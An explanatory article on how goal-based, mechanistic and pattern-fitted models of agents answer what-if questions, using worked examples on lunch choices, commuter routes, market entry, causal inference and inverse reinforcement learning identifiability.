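# How goal-based and mechanistic models of agents answer what-if questions

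## What are goal-based and mechanistic models, and what is a what-if question?

Here, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a shopper, a driver, a mouse or a chess program. A model of an agent takes a description of a situation and returns a prediction of what the agent will do in it. Economists, psychologists and engineers most want these predictions when something is about to change, such as when a government plans a tax or a city closes a road, which is also when they have the least data on how people will respond. There are two broad ways to make these predictions. One is to infer what the agent is trying to achieve and work out the best action in the new situation. The other is to describe the process that produces the agent's actions, including its habits and biases, and work out what action that process would produce in the new situation.

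### Three models of one lunch

Maria, an office worker, buys the £4 lentil soup in her company's canteen on most working days. Three modellers each try to predict what she will eat next Tuesday.

A goal-based model predicts an agent's actions from its goals, its beliefs and the options open to it. For example, Maria wants a warm, filling meal for little money, and she has half an hour. She believes that the soup costs £4 and that the sandwich shop across the road charges £7 and has a queue. The modeller writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome based on how much she values it, then scores her options and predicts that she will choose the highest-scoring one, the soup.

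The second builds a mechanistic model, a model of the process that produces the agent's actions, including its habits, biases and limits. At noon Maria gets up when her colleagues do. The soup counter is nearest the canteen door, and after several hundred lunches, the sight of it is enough to make her take soup again without comparing the options. This is a habit, which means that a familiar context triggers the action, and she may repeat it even when it no longer serves her goal.

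The third modeller collects two years of till receipts and trains a pattern-fitted model, a flexible predictor (often a neural network) that maps situations to actions with no stated goals or process. The model takes the weekday, weather, menu and prices as inputs and gives a probability for each dish, with soup the most likely.

All three modellers are right about Tuesday, so we can't use that day to distinguish their models. Suppose the canteen then doubles the price of the soup. The first modeller changes the price in the model and scores the options again, which is called replanning. The sandwich shop probably now scores highest. The second predicts soup because the colleagues and the counter haven't moved, at least until the higher bill at the till breaks the routine. The third has soup receipts only at prices between £3.80 and £4.20, so the prediction at £8 depends on how the fitted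 function happens to extrapolate beyond that range.

The first two kinds can coincide. If Maria really does stand at the door comparing prices, then describing her comparison also describes the process. But a goal-based model does not need that to be true. In the classic statement of the approach, *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) pointed out that one can predict a chess computer by following its program, or by ignoring the program and working out the best move given the goals of chess and the information the computer has. He named the second method the intentional stance, and in *True Believers* (1981) he set out its steps. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

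### Why a pattern-fitted model is not a mechanistic one

The two are easy to confuse because neither mentions goals and a neural network is itself a mechanism. But a network can reproduce Maria's choices through a process that has nothing in common with the way she makes them. The clearest demonstration of this comes from planetary motion, where people agree on the true mechanism.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws. On solar systems outside the training set, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then trained the network a little more to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. Under Newton's law, that force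 depends on both masses and the distance between them. The best-fitting formula was different in each of five samples of solar systems, and in three of them it did not include distance at all. A comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets very precisely as ellipses, but his description included no masses or forces. An astronomer who had only the ellipses could not have worked out what the Earth would do if the sun lost half its mass.

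A model trained to fit patterns can sometimes learn the mechanism. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) took up the same planetary problem but changed the training. They represented positions as continuous numbers instead of dividing space into thousands of unrelated bins, added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up, and varied how much of the past the network could use. With a long history, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With only the last few positions, they report, it came to represent Newton's forces. The researchers had supplied part of the answer by limiting the history, because under Newton's laws the next position depends only on the most recent ones. A good prediction score alone does not show which of the two a network has learned.

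Most published comparisons in research on human behaviour test a goal-based model against one fitted to patterns in past choices. If the goal-based model does better, that doesn't show it would also do better than a correct account of the person's habits and biases, a comparison researchers usually haven't tried.

### Observing, intervening, and asking about one individual

A what-if question asks what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different. The usual tool for making such questions exact is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It is a list of variables with a rule for each one. The rule gives the variable's value from its direct causes plus some background factors that the model leaves unexplained, and the model assigns probabilities to those background factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's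 Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write each rule as

v ← f(pa, u)

where pa stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of v, and u for the background factors. In a model of Maria's lunch the direct causes might be the prices, the menu and the company, and the background factors would cover a bad night's sleep or a colleague's birthday. Every rule stays fixed unless somebody deliberately changes it.

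Goal-based and mechanistic models both fit this form. They differ in one line, the agent's decision rule, which machine-learning researchers call a policy. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) write an AI system's decision rule as a maximisation, in which the system picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world. A mechanistic modeller would write out the steps that lead to the choice, whether the choice is good or bad.

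Once we know the rules, we can distinguish three questions that sound alike. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate them with an invented population of patients. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these, 95% also have high blood pressure, while none of the other patients do. Doctors prescribe a drug to 90% of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

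Someone who only observes this population finds that 74% of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks very effective. The 74% is P(survival | drug).

Now suppose a health official gives the drug to everybody. In the model, we replace the doctors' prescribing rule with "drug = yes". Survival falls to 25%, compared with 40% if the official withholds the drug from everybody. The drug therefore harms the average patient, and it looked good only because the doctors were giving it mostly to the people it helps. A question like this, about what would happen if someone deliberately changed something, is called an interventional question, and is written P(survival | do(drug)).

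The remaining question concerns one person. A patient went without the drug and died. Would she have lived if she had taken it? This is an individual counterfactual, a question about what a particular individual would have done or undergone, given what in fact happened. To answer it, we first use the facts of the case to revise our estimate of the background factors. About 98% of the patients who died untreated lacked resistance, so she very probably lacked it too, in which case the drug would not have saved her. Her chance of surviving with the drug is therefore about 2%. For a patient who went untreated and survived, that chance is about 11%, so the drug would have killed roughly nine in ten of these patients. For a patient we know nothing about, it is the official's 25%.

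No trial could measure that 2%. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short undated note on Pearl's scheme, points out that researchers cannot re-run an experiment on people who have already had the treatment to see how they would have fared without it. The same distinction applies to the canteen. "How many of the staff would buy the soup at £8?" is an interventional question, which a canteen manager could answer by trying that price. "Maria bought the soup on Tuesday at £4; would she have bought it that day at £8?" is an individual counterfactual, which the manager cannot test because no one can go back and offer her the soup at £8 that day.

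Collecting more observational records usually doesn't reveal what an intervention would do. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two sets of rules that generate identical data, in which treatment and recovery look unrelated and half of all patients recover. Under one set the treatment does nothing, while under the other, treating everybody would raise recovery to three quarters. They prove that for almost every structural causal model, observations leave some interventional questions open, and experiments leave some counterfactual ones open. So the canteen's ordinary till receipts don't justify a pattern-fitted model's prediction about a price rise. If the canteen had varied its prices at random, the receipts would record an experiment, and the same model could predict quite well the effects of the prices the canteen had tried.

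### Five things that can change

What-if questions about agents also differ in what is changed.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The surroundings: which actions are possible and what they lead to | The canteen closes for repairs | Maria's tastes and budget |
| The payoffs: what an outcome costs or brings | The soup goes from £4 to £8 | The dishes and the room |
| What the agent knows | A colleague tells Maria that the soup is, and always was, very salty | The soup |
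| How the options are presented | The menu board lists the salad first, in larger letters | Every dish and every price |
| The agent's own workings | A new medicine dulls Maria's appetite | The canteen and everything in it |

Payoffs here are the external gains and losses that result from an action. If Maria comes to care less about money, that is a change in her own workings, not in her payoffs. These kinds of change can overlap. For example, a sales tax that is added at the register but not shown on the shelf label changes the shopper's payoff, but she may not know about it until she pays. Real reforms also often change three or four of these things at once.

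The presentation row is awkward for goal-based models. Larger letters don't change Maria's goals, her options or, if she already knows the menu, her beliefs, so the simplest goal-based model predicts that she will order what she ordered before. Changes to an agent's own workings raise a different problem, which Dennett illustrates with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, because they know what alarm clocks are for. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that knowledge is useless, and predicting what the clock will do requires physics.

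### Cases outside the data

A case is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the cases used to build the model. Sometimes the difference is obvious, as with soup at £8. Many curves fit the same two years of receipts but diverge above £4.20, and the receipts provide no evidence for one curve over another.

The other kind is harder to spot because each case looks familiar and only the process behind the cases has changed. Bellot and colleagues define an environment as shifted when either the rule for some variable or the probabilities of its background factors have changed. The health official's decision is one such shift. The hospital has seen treated patients before, both with and without high blood pressure. Yet a forecast that gives every treated patient a 74% chance of survival, which was exactly right on average under the doctors' rule, is too high by a factor of three the day after the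 official's order.

Accuracy on familiar cases doesn't guarantee accuracy on new ones, because a model only needs to capture what the familiar task requires. Vafa and colleagues found this in networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from transcripts of games. When they trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the wrong board often matched those on the right one. The networks had kept enough of the board to predict the next move, but they did worse on new tasks that depended on the rest of it.

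Both goal-based and mechanistic models can have this problem. Perhaps Maria cares little about money and goes to the canteen to be with other people. A model with that goal predicts soup on every ordinary Tuesday, just like the model in which she wants to save money, and their predictions differ only when the price goes up. A mechanistic model that gives her the wrong habit can also predict her lunches correctly until then.

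The question is which kind of model gives better answers once one of the five things in the table has changed, and whether the same kind is better for every row. This matters in practice to LawZero, an organisation that has proposed a "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Much of the world it would have to predict consists of people, so its builders would need to know whether it should learn what people want, how they come to act, or some of each.

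## Why can a goal-based model predict behaviour in surroundings it has never seen?

An agent's behaviour depends on what it wants and what its surroundings allow. A record of past behaviour mixes the two. For example, someone who takes the train every morning may love trains, or may just live next to the station. If a modeller can separate the goal from the surroundings, they can keep the goal and predict what the agent would do in new surroundings. When a canteen doubles the price of soup, a modeller who knows what a customer wants only has to change the price and score the customer's options again.

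### Replanning step by step

The modeller first infers a reward function from the agent's past behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) defined this task as finding a reward function for which the observed behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the modeller also needs a rule for choosing one. The modeller then keeps that reward function fixed and replaces the description of the environment, meaning which actions are possible in each situation and where they lead. Finally, the modeller works out which actions would earn the most reward in the new environment and predicts those.

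To predict behaviour in new surroundings, a goal-based model needs new information only about the environment. For example, an engineer can measure the length of a detour before any driver has taken it.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, in a town with 1,000 junctions, a decision rule for driving to one workplace has to list a turn for each junction, and a rule that covers every possible destination has about a million entries. The goal "arrive as soon as possible" fits on one line, and it stays the same when the council makes a street one-way and many of those entries change.

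To predict anything from the line, the modeller also needs a map of the town and a way of searching it for the fastest route. Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so the one the modeller picked may fail elsewhere. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models, nobody can guarantee that a reward function learned in one environment will work in another, even a very similar one.

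### The choice formula

A model that always predicted the best action would put every commuter on the fastest route, whereas real commuters spread out over several. Modellers often allow for this by making an action more probable the higher its utility, which is the value the reward function gives to its results:

P(a) = exp(b × U(a)) / Σ exp(b × U(a′))

U(a) is the utility of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions a′ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant b sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher utility. If b is 0, every action is equally likely, and if b is very large, the agent almost always takes the best one.

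*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, treats learned behaviour as the solution to a planning problem. Its method applies the exponential formula to whole sequences of actions, adding up the reward along the way. Many formulas would reproduce the averages in the data, such as average travel time, but *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the exponential one is the most random of these, so it adds no further assumptions about the agent. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same formula for human drivers.

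### Three routes to work

Suppose a town's commuters choose between three routes, which take 20, 25 and 40 minutes. They care only about time, so the utility of each route is minus its travel time in minutes. In a survey, 72% take the first route, 27% the second and 1% the third.

To find b, the modeller tries a value and compares the result with the survey. With b = 0.1 per minute, the formula gives an average journey of 23.3 minutes. The real average is 21.6 minutes, so commuters must care more about time than this value implies. The modeller therefore raises b, and at b = 0.2 the averages match. The three routes then get weights of exp(−4), exp(−5) and exp(−8), or about 0.0183, 0.0067 and 0.0003. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the shares in the survey.

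Now the modeller can change the town.

| Situation | First route | Second route | Third route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| The first route closes | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| The third route is cut to 15 minutes | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| The third route is cut to 15 minutes, but 60% of commuters never reconsider | 53% | 20% | 27% |

A table of past frequencies, the simplest pattern-fitted model, predicts the effect of the closure as well as the goal-based model does. If we remove the closed route from the table and rescale the other two shares, the second route again gets about 95%. The two methods agree because, in the formula, the ratio between two routes' shares depends only on those two routes, so removing another route doesn't change it.

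The two models do make different predictions for the faster third route. The table contains no travel times, so it still gives that route 1%, while the goal-based model gives it 67%. As with the canteen's prices, adding travel times to a pattern-fitted model would help only if those times had varied in the past.

The last row of the table assumes that 60% of commuters repeat yesterday's route without thinking about it. Only the other 40% respond to the improvement, so the third route gets 0.4 × 67% + 0.6 × 1%, or about 27%. The goal-based model's prediction of 67% is then far too high. The mechanistic model is right, but only because we assumed that these commuters have exactly the habit it describes.

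The same habit would not change the result of the closure. People who always take the first route would find it shut and have to choose again, and if they chose according to the formula, the second route would still end up with 95%. Because a closure forces a new choice and an improvement does not, a researcher who tested replanning only on closures could easily conclude that people replan much more than they do.

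Some evidence suggests that real commuters miss better routes until something forces them to look. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, estimated that a significant fraction of London Underground passengers were not taking their best route, and that a strike made many of them try others, which led to lasting changes in route.

### Why small errors can compound

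Driving a chosen route takes hundreds of decisions, and pattern-fitted models have particular difficulty with such long sequences. Bagnell (2015) illustrates this in *An Invitation to Imitation* with a racing video game. A person drives round the track while a program records each screen image and the steering angle that went with it. The program then fits a simple formula that predicts the angle from the image. The formula predicts the person's steering well, even on images held back from the fitting. But when the formula is used to steer, the car leaves the road three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra training data of the same kind fixes this.

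A small steering error moves the car away from the middle of the road. The person rarely drove there, so the program has few examples of what to do and is more likely to make another error, which takes the car somewhere the person drove even less often.

Suppose a model gets 1 in 100 decisions wrong in familiar situations and has to make 100 decisions in a row. If its errors were independent, we would expect one mistake. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to a situation so unfamiliar that the model gets every later decision wrong too, and we would expect about 37 mistakes. With T decisions and an error rate of ε, the expected number of mistakes is Tε if errors are independent, but it can grow with T²ε if they compound. When they compound this way, doubling the length of a short sequence roughly quadruples the mistakes.

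The same thing happens when a modeller forecasts a commuter's whole journey from the front door, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted turn. It doesn't happen if the modeller can see where the commuter is before predicting each turn.

A goal-based model with a map can recover from a wrong prediction. If it wrongly predicts a left turn, it can still plan a route to the office from the street that turn leads to, even if no commuter in the data ever drove down that street. It needs the map to do this. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies tasks such as steering, where the action can vary smoothly. It proves that in some such tasks a simple imitator's errors grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, even though small disturbances would die out by themselves. The result also covers inverse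 reinforcement learning when the learner has only the demonstrations and doesn't know how the environment responds to actions. A learner that does know this can avoid the problem, though it may need a great deal of computation.

Pattern-fitted models can also do better than the racing program. Bagnell describes a method called DAgger, in which the program drives and the teacher supplies the correct steering angle for each situation the program gets into. With the same number of examples from the teacher, failures fell to almost none per lap. Both programs were pattern-fitted, so the improvement came from having examples of how to recover.

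Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitators can sometimes avoid compounding errors even without a teacher. They trained imitators with a score that heavily penalises giving a low probability to the action the expert took. They proved that the imitator's shortfall in total reward need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total is capped, the same decision rule applies at every step and the expert's own rule is among those the imitator could learn. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues reply that guarantees of this kind rely on matching the expert's actions more exactly than is possible when actions vary smoothly. The guarantees also apply only when the imitator works in the same environment as the expert, so they do not cover changes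 such as a road closure.

### Infants expect the shortest path

People seem to use something like replanning from a very young age. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues tested this in infants (*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, 1995), and Csibra describes the experiment and several that followed (*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, 2003). The infants repeatedly watched an animation in which a ball jumped over a barrier to reach another ball. The researchers then removed the barrier and showed two new versions, one in which the ball made the same jump with nothing in its way and one in which it went straight across.

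Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. At nine and twelve months, they looked longer at the jump than at the straight path, although they had seen the jump many times and had never seen the ball go straight. An infant who had learned only how the ball usually moves would have found the straight path more surprising. In a control version, the barrier stood behind the ball from the beginning, so the jump served no purpose, and infants who watched it did not come to expect the straight path.

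An experiment with another animation shows that 12-month-olds can do this even when they never see the agent reach its goal. A large ball chased a small one. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers, and the large ball went around them. When the researchers widened the gap, infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour than if it followed the small one through.

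Csibra argues that infants can do this without attributing beliefs or desires to the ball. They only need to connect its movement, its surroundings and where it ends up, and to assume that it moves efficiently. If that is right, their method can't account for an agent that hasn't noticed that the barrier is gone. The experiments can't show that goal-based predictions are accurate, since the researchers decided how the balls would move. But they do suggest that infants make goal-based predictions rather than merely expecting a familiar pattern to continue.

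### Agents that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents by this kind of adaptation, as systems that would change their decision rule if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition is narrower than one that includes anything that chooses between actions. It excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

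The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares in a row. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by heading right and 30% by heading left. If the experimenters make the left square the more likely one, a mouse that knows this will head left. If they instead leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, it should also head left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right. A modeller who knows that the mouse wants cheese can predict this odd behaviour without ever having seen it.

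But the mouse has to know about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before the agent settles on its decision rule from those made afterwards, because the agent can take only the earlier ones into account. If the experimenters move the cheese secretly, the mouse keeps heading right and finds it only 30% of the time. Similarly, commuters who hear about a closure the night before can choose another route, but those who learn of it at the barrier have already travelled to the wrong station.

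Some systems never adapt by themselves. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with its design process. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a decision rule to earn more reward. The rule is fixed once training ends, so replanning predicts what the system would do if someone retrained it in the new environment, and may be quite wrong about what it will do there without retraining.

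To apply the definition, a modeller must separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, which govern how the ordinary ones behave. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that no criterion determines which variables count as mechanisms, and that one can write essentially the same causal model with or without them. Kenton and colleagues' procedure then finds an agent in one version and none in the other. A more important limitation for prediction is that a system can respond to new circumstances by changing its behaviour for the worse, so we cannot assume that an agent in this sense will find the best action.

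### When replanning predicts well

A modeller can rely on replanning when the agent's goal stays the same, the agent notices the change and can find the better action, and the modeller describes the new environment correctly.

The goal can change at the same time as the surroundings. If the third route gets faster in the same month that schools reopen, some parents will want a route that passes the school, and a model based only on travel time will predict the wrong route for them.

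Commuters usually notice when their line closes, because they can no longer travel on it, but they may not notice when another route becomes 25 minutes faster. The 60% of commuters in the example who never reconsider may not have heard about the change, in which case a poster campaign could bring the third route's share much closer to 67%. If they have heard but keep to their usual route out of habit, posters would do little.

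Finding the better action is easy with three routes and a list of times, but much harder in a large network. Larcom and colleagues found that the strike had a bigger effect on passengers from areas where the Underground map distorts distances more. These passengers already wanted a quick journey, but the map made it harder for them to tell which one was quick. If a model gives them the correct distances, it will predict that they take routes they don't know are faster.

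Even if the modeller is right about the commuters' goal and how well they pursue it, a mistake about the new environment can make the forecast wrong. The forecast that 95% of commuters will take the second route after the closure assumes that it still takes 25 minutes, but more than three times as many people would now be using it. If crowding raises the time to 35 minutes, the formula's forecast for the second route falls to 73%, with the rest taking the third.

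## Which what-if questions can past behaviour answer?

Replanning starts from a goal, and several goals often fit the same past behaviour. Sam drives to work along Elm Street every morning, which takes 20 minutes. The route along Oak Street would take 25. He may want to get to work quickly, or he may like Elm Street enough to put up with a much longer drive. His past trips fit both goals. Then the council reroutes Elm Street around a building site, and the journey along it takes 35 minutes. Sam will switch to Oak Street if he wants to be quick, but he will stay on Elm Street if he likes it that much.

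Other questions about Sam have the same answer under both goals. If roadworks slow down Oak Street, he will stay on Elm Street, and if the council closes Elm Street, he will take Oak Street. Economists call an answer identified when the available data and stated assumptions allow only that answer. Sam's response to a closure is identified in this sense, even though his goal is not.

The rivals in this example are both goal-based models, but different strengths of habit can also fit one record equally well.

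### Rewards that cancel out

More data on Sam's ordinary trips might not help, because some reward functions differ at every step and still give each route the same total. The standard recipe for making them is potential-based reward shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

R is the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The potential Φ assigns any number to each situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the value now of one unit of reward at the next step. Under the new reward function R′, the agent gains a situation's potential on arriving there and loses it on leaving, so the potentials along a route cancel. If the destination has a potential of 0, only the starting point's potential remains. This is the same for every route, so the agent ranks the routes exactly as before.

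Suppose Sam wants to be quick, so his reward is minus the number of minutes, and γ is 1. Turning left at home brings him to Elm Street in 5 minutes, and driving along it takes another 15. Turning right brings him to Oak Street in 5 minutes, and driving along it takes another 20. Now suppose Elm Street has a potential of 15 and every other place has a potential of 0. The reward for the left turn rises from −5 to +10, and the reward for driving along Elm Street falls from −15 to −30. The total for the Elm Street route is still −20, compared with −25 for the Oak Street route.

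Next, the council diverts everyone who turns left onto a bypass 30 minutes from work. Sam's commute now takes 35 minutes if he turns left and 25 if he turns right, so he turns right. The formula gives the same prediction, because its bonus depends on arriving at Elm Street and Sam no longer arrives there. But many inverse reinforcement learning methods assign a reward to each pair of situation and action, regardless of where the action leads. A modeller who has recorded "+10 for turning left at home" now calculates 10 − 30 = −20 for the left turn and −25 for the right, and wrongly predicts that Sam will turn left. The bonus didn't affect predictions while a left turn led to Elm Street, because the same amount was subtracted there.

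### Firms that enter and leave a market

Economists know this problem from dynamic discrete choice models, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a few options and considers how each choice affects its later ones, such as a firm deciding every year whether to be in a market. With two options and six situations, the model has twelve payoffs. The data contain only six independent frequencies, one for each situation, so six payoffs remain free.

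Researchers usually deal with this by setting some payoffs to zero. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), one of several works to warn about this practice, notes that zeroing one option's payoffs is harmless in static models, where choices have no later effects, but not in dynamic ones. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, illustrate the problem with an invented firm that pays 9 to enter a market, pays a fixed cost of 5.5 in each later period that it stays, and receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. They estimated the firm's costs from its behaviour twice, once with the scrap value set to zero and once with the fixed cost set to zero.

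| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entering when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with a grant of 0.9 for entering | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

All three models reproduce the firm's past behaviour perfectly. In the true model, a firm that enters and leaves one period later pays 9 and gets back 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, that 10 is worth 9.5 at the time of entry, so the firm gains 0.5. It gains the same in the other two models. In one it receives 0.5 for entering and nothing for leaving, and in the other it pays 113.5 to enter and gets back an amount worth 114 at the time of entry. These two are shaped versions of the true model, with potentials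 of 10 and −110 respectively for being in the market.

A grant of 0.9 adds the same amount to each model and the potentials still cancel, so the three forecasts agree. A 10% subsidy on the entry cost adds a different amount to each model. It is worth 0.9 to the real firm. In the model with no scrap value, the entry cost is negative, so the subsidy acts as a small tax and the forecast goes in the wrong direction. In the model with no fixed cost, the subsidy is worth 11.35, more than the entire true entry cost.

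Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which kinds of change allow a single forecast even though the payoffs themselves remain unknown.

| What changes | Is the response identified? |
|---|---|
| A known sum is added to a payoff | Yes |
| An option disappears | Yes, if the remaining options still lead where they did |
| One payoff changes by a percentage | Generally not |
| One group gets another group's payoff for a single option | No |
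| Actions lead somewhere new, or conditions develop differently | Generally not |
| A new option appears | Only if its payoffs and consequences are a suitable mixture of those of existing options |

Replanning seems most useful when actions have new consequences, but in a dynamic model the agent's response to such a change often cannot be predicted from choices observed in a single setting. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, give the example of a hotel chain that buys land when it opens in a small town and sells it when it leaves. If land prices began to follow a different course, the chain's response would depend on what it expected to recover from a sale, which a model with the scrap value set to zero leaves out. In their numerical examples, such shortcuts could even reverse the sign of the predicted effect.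 Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, also found that the response to this kind of change is not identified.

Further assumptions can help answer a what-if question. In the invented market, the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value don't depend on demand, so all three models gave the same forecast, an 87% chance of entry, when Kalouptsidi and colleagues changed how demand varied over time. If the real scrap value had risen and fallen with demand, that agreement would have been misleading.

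The discount factor, the weight a firm gives to later profits, is another unknown. A firm may stay out of a market because entry is expensive or because it cares little about later profits. As *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts, researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using choices alone unless they restrict what the firm's preferences can be. Many studies assume a value for the discount factor.

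The same difficulty affects forecasts about real policies. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used records from several hundred counties to model whether American landowners plant crops on a field or leave it out of crops. One version of the model followed earlier work and set certain costs of leaving a field out of crops to zero. The other estimated those costs from farmland resale prices. Both versions forecast that a lasting 10% rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 5.7%. But for a change resembling a fertiliser tax, one forecast more cropland and the other less.

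Farmers who rest a field for a year can save on fertiliser, because the soil recovers. The researchers represented the tax as an extra cost of replanting, equal to a tenth of the benefit of this rest. In the version with the zeros, replanting appeared to cost about $2,600 an acre after a year's rest and $700 without one. The benefit of rest therefore appeared to be negative, which turned the tax into a subsidy. With land prices included, the costs were about $1,100 with rest and $1,200 without, and the tax reduced planting, as one would expect. The researchers also used the land prices to test the zeros, and rejected them. This assumes that a field's sale price equals its value to the owner.

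Where the data allow several answers, a researcher can still report the whole range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues study how narrow such ranges can be made in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Even when the data allow only one answer, it depends on the model's assumptions, which may prove wrong when a government introduces the policy.

### Seeing the same goal in a second setting

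If we had a record of Sam's trips from a week when Elm Street took 35 minutes, we could tell whether he takes it to be quick or because he likes the street. We couldn't tell from a week of delays on Oak Street, because he would stay on Elm Street under either goal. To tell rival goals apart, we need a second setting where they lead to different actions.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turned this idea into a method. A learner that can choose any environment in which to watch an agent can determine the agent's reward function to a given precision, and the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of situations. The paper also describes a learner with a limited choice of environments, which picks each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as it can.

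Observing an agent in two environments is often enough to determine its reward function, except for a constant that doesn't affect any choice. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves this for agents that choose with a degree of randomness, as in the exponential choice formula. The two environments must differ suitably in where actions lead or in how much the agents discount the future. A false bonus can then go undetected only if it cancels out in both environments. On Sam's old map, the bonus for turning left cancels out on Elm Street. After the diversion nothing cancels it, so the modeller who recorded it wrongly expects Sam to turn left.

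*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a reward function determined in this way can be used for planning in any other environment where the agent has the same goal. The paper also gives a case, involving variables the agents do not control, in which observing several agents is not enough.

These proofs assume that we know exactly how often each agent takes each action. Real records are finite, so *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets a weaker requirement. It counts a reward function as transferable if an agent that planned with it would lose at most a small amount, ε, in every environment of a given set. It then examines how closely the reward function must fit the observed agents to guarantee this.

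For people, the hardest condition to check may be that the goal was the same in both settings, since goals can change with the surroundings. Using two different drivers has a similar problem, because one may care more about speed than the other does.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Even if we know an agent's goal, we can't always predict what it will do in a new situation, because its past behaviour may not reveal what it believes about that situation. Bellot and colleagues study this problem for an AI system whose goal is known. They assume that the system maximises expected utility and that it is "grounded", meaning that its internal model is right about the effects of each decision in the setting where we have observed it. The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility, and has data on every decision.

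Their example is a system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to give patients the best chance of recovery. Two in five patients have a particular level of blood pressure. Of these, half recover with treatment A and all recover with treatment B. The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will it choose?

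For the two in five who would have had that level anyway, the record shows how many recover with each treatment. For the other three in five, the system has never seen what the treatments do at the new level, so it could expect anything from none to all of them to recover. Across all patients, it could expect 40% to 100% to recover with treatment B and 20% to 80% with treatment A. Because these ranges overlap, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both match the record exactly. In one, 80% would recover with B and 20% with A, while in the other, 40% would recover with B and 80% with A.

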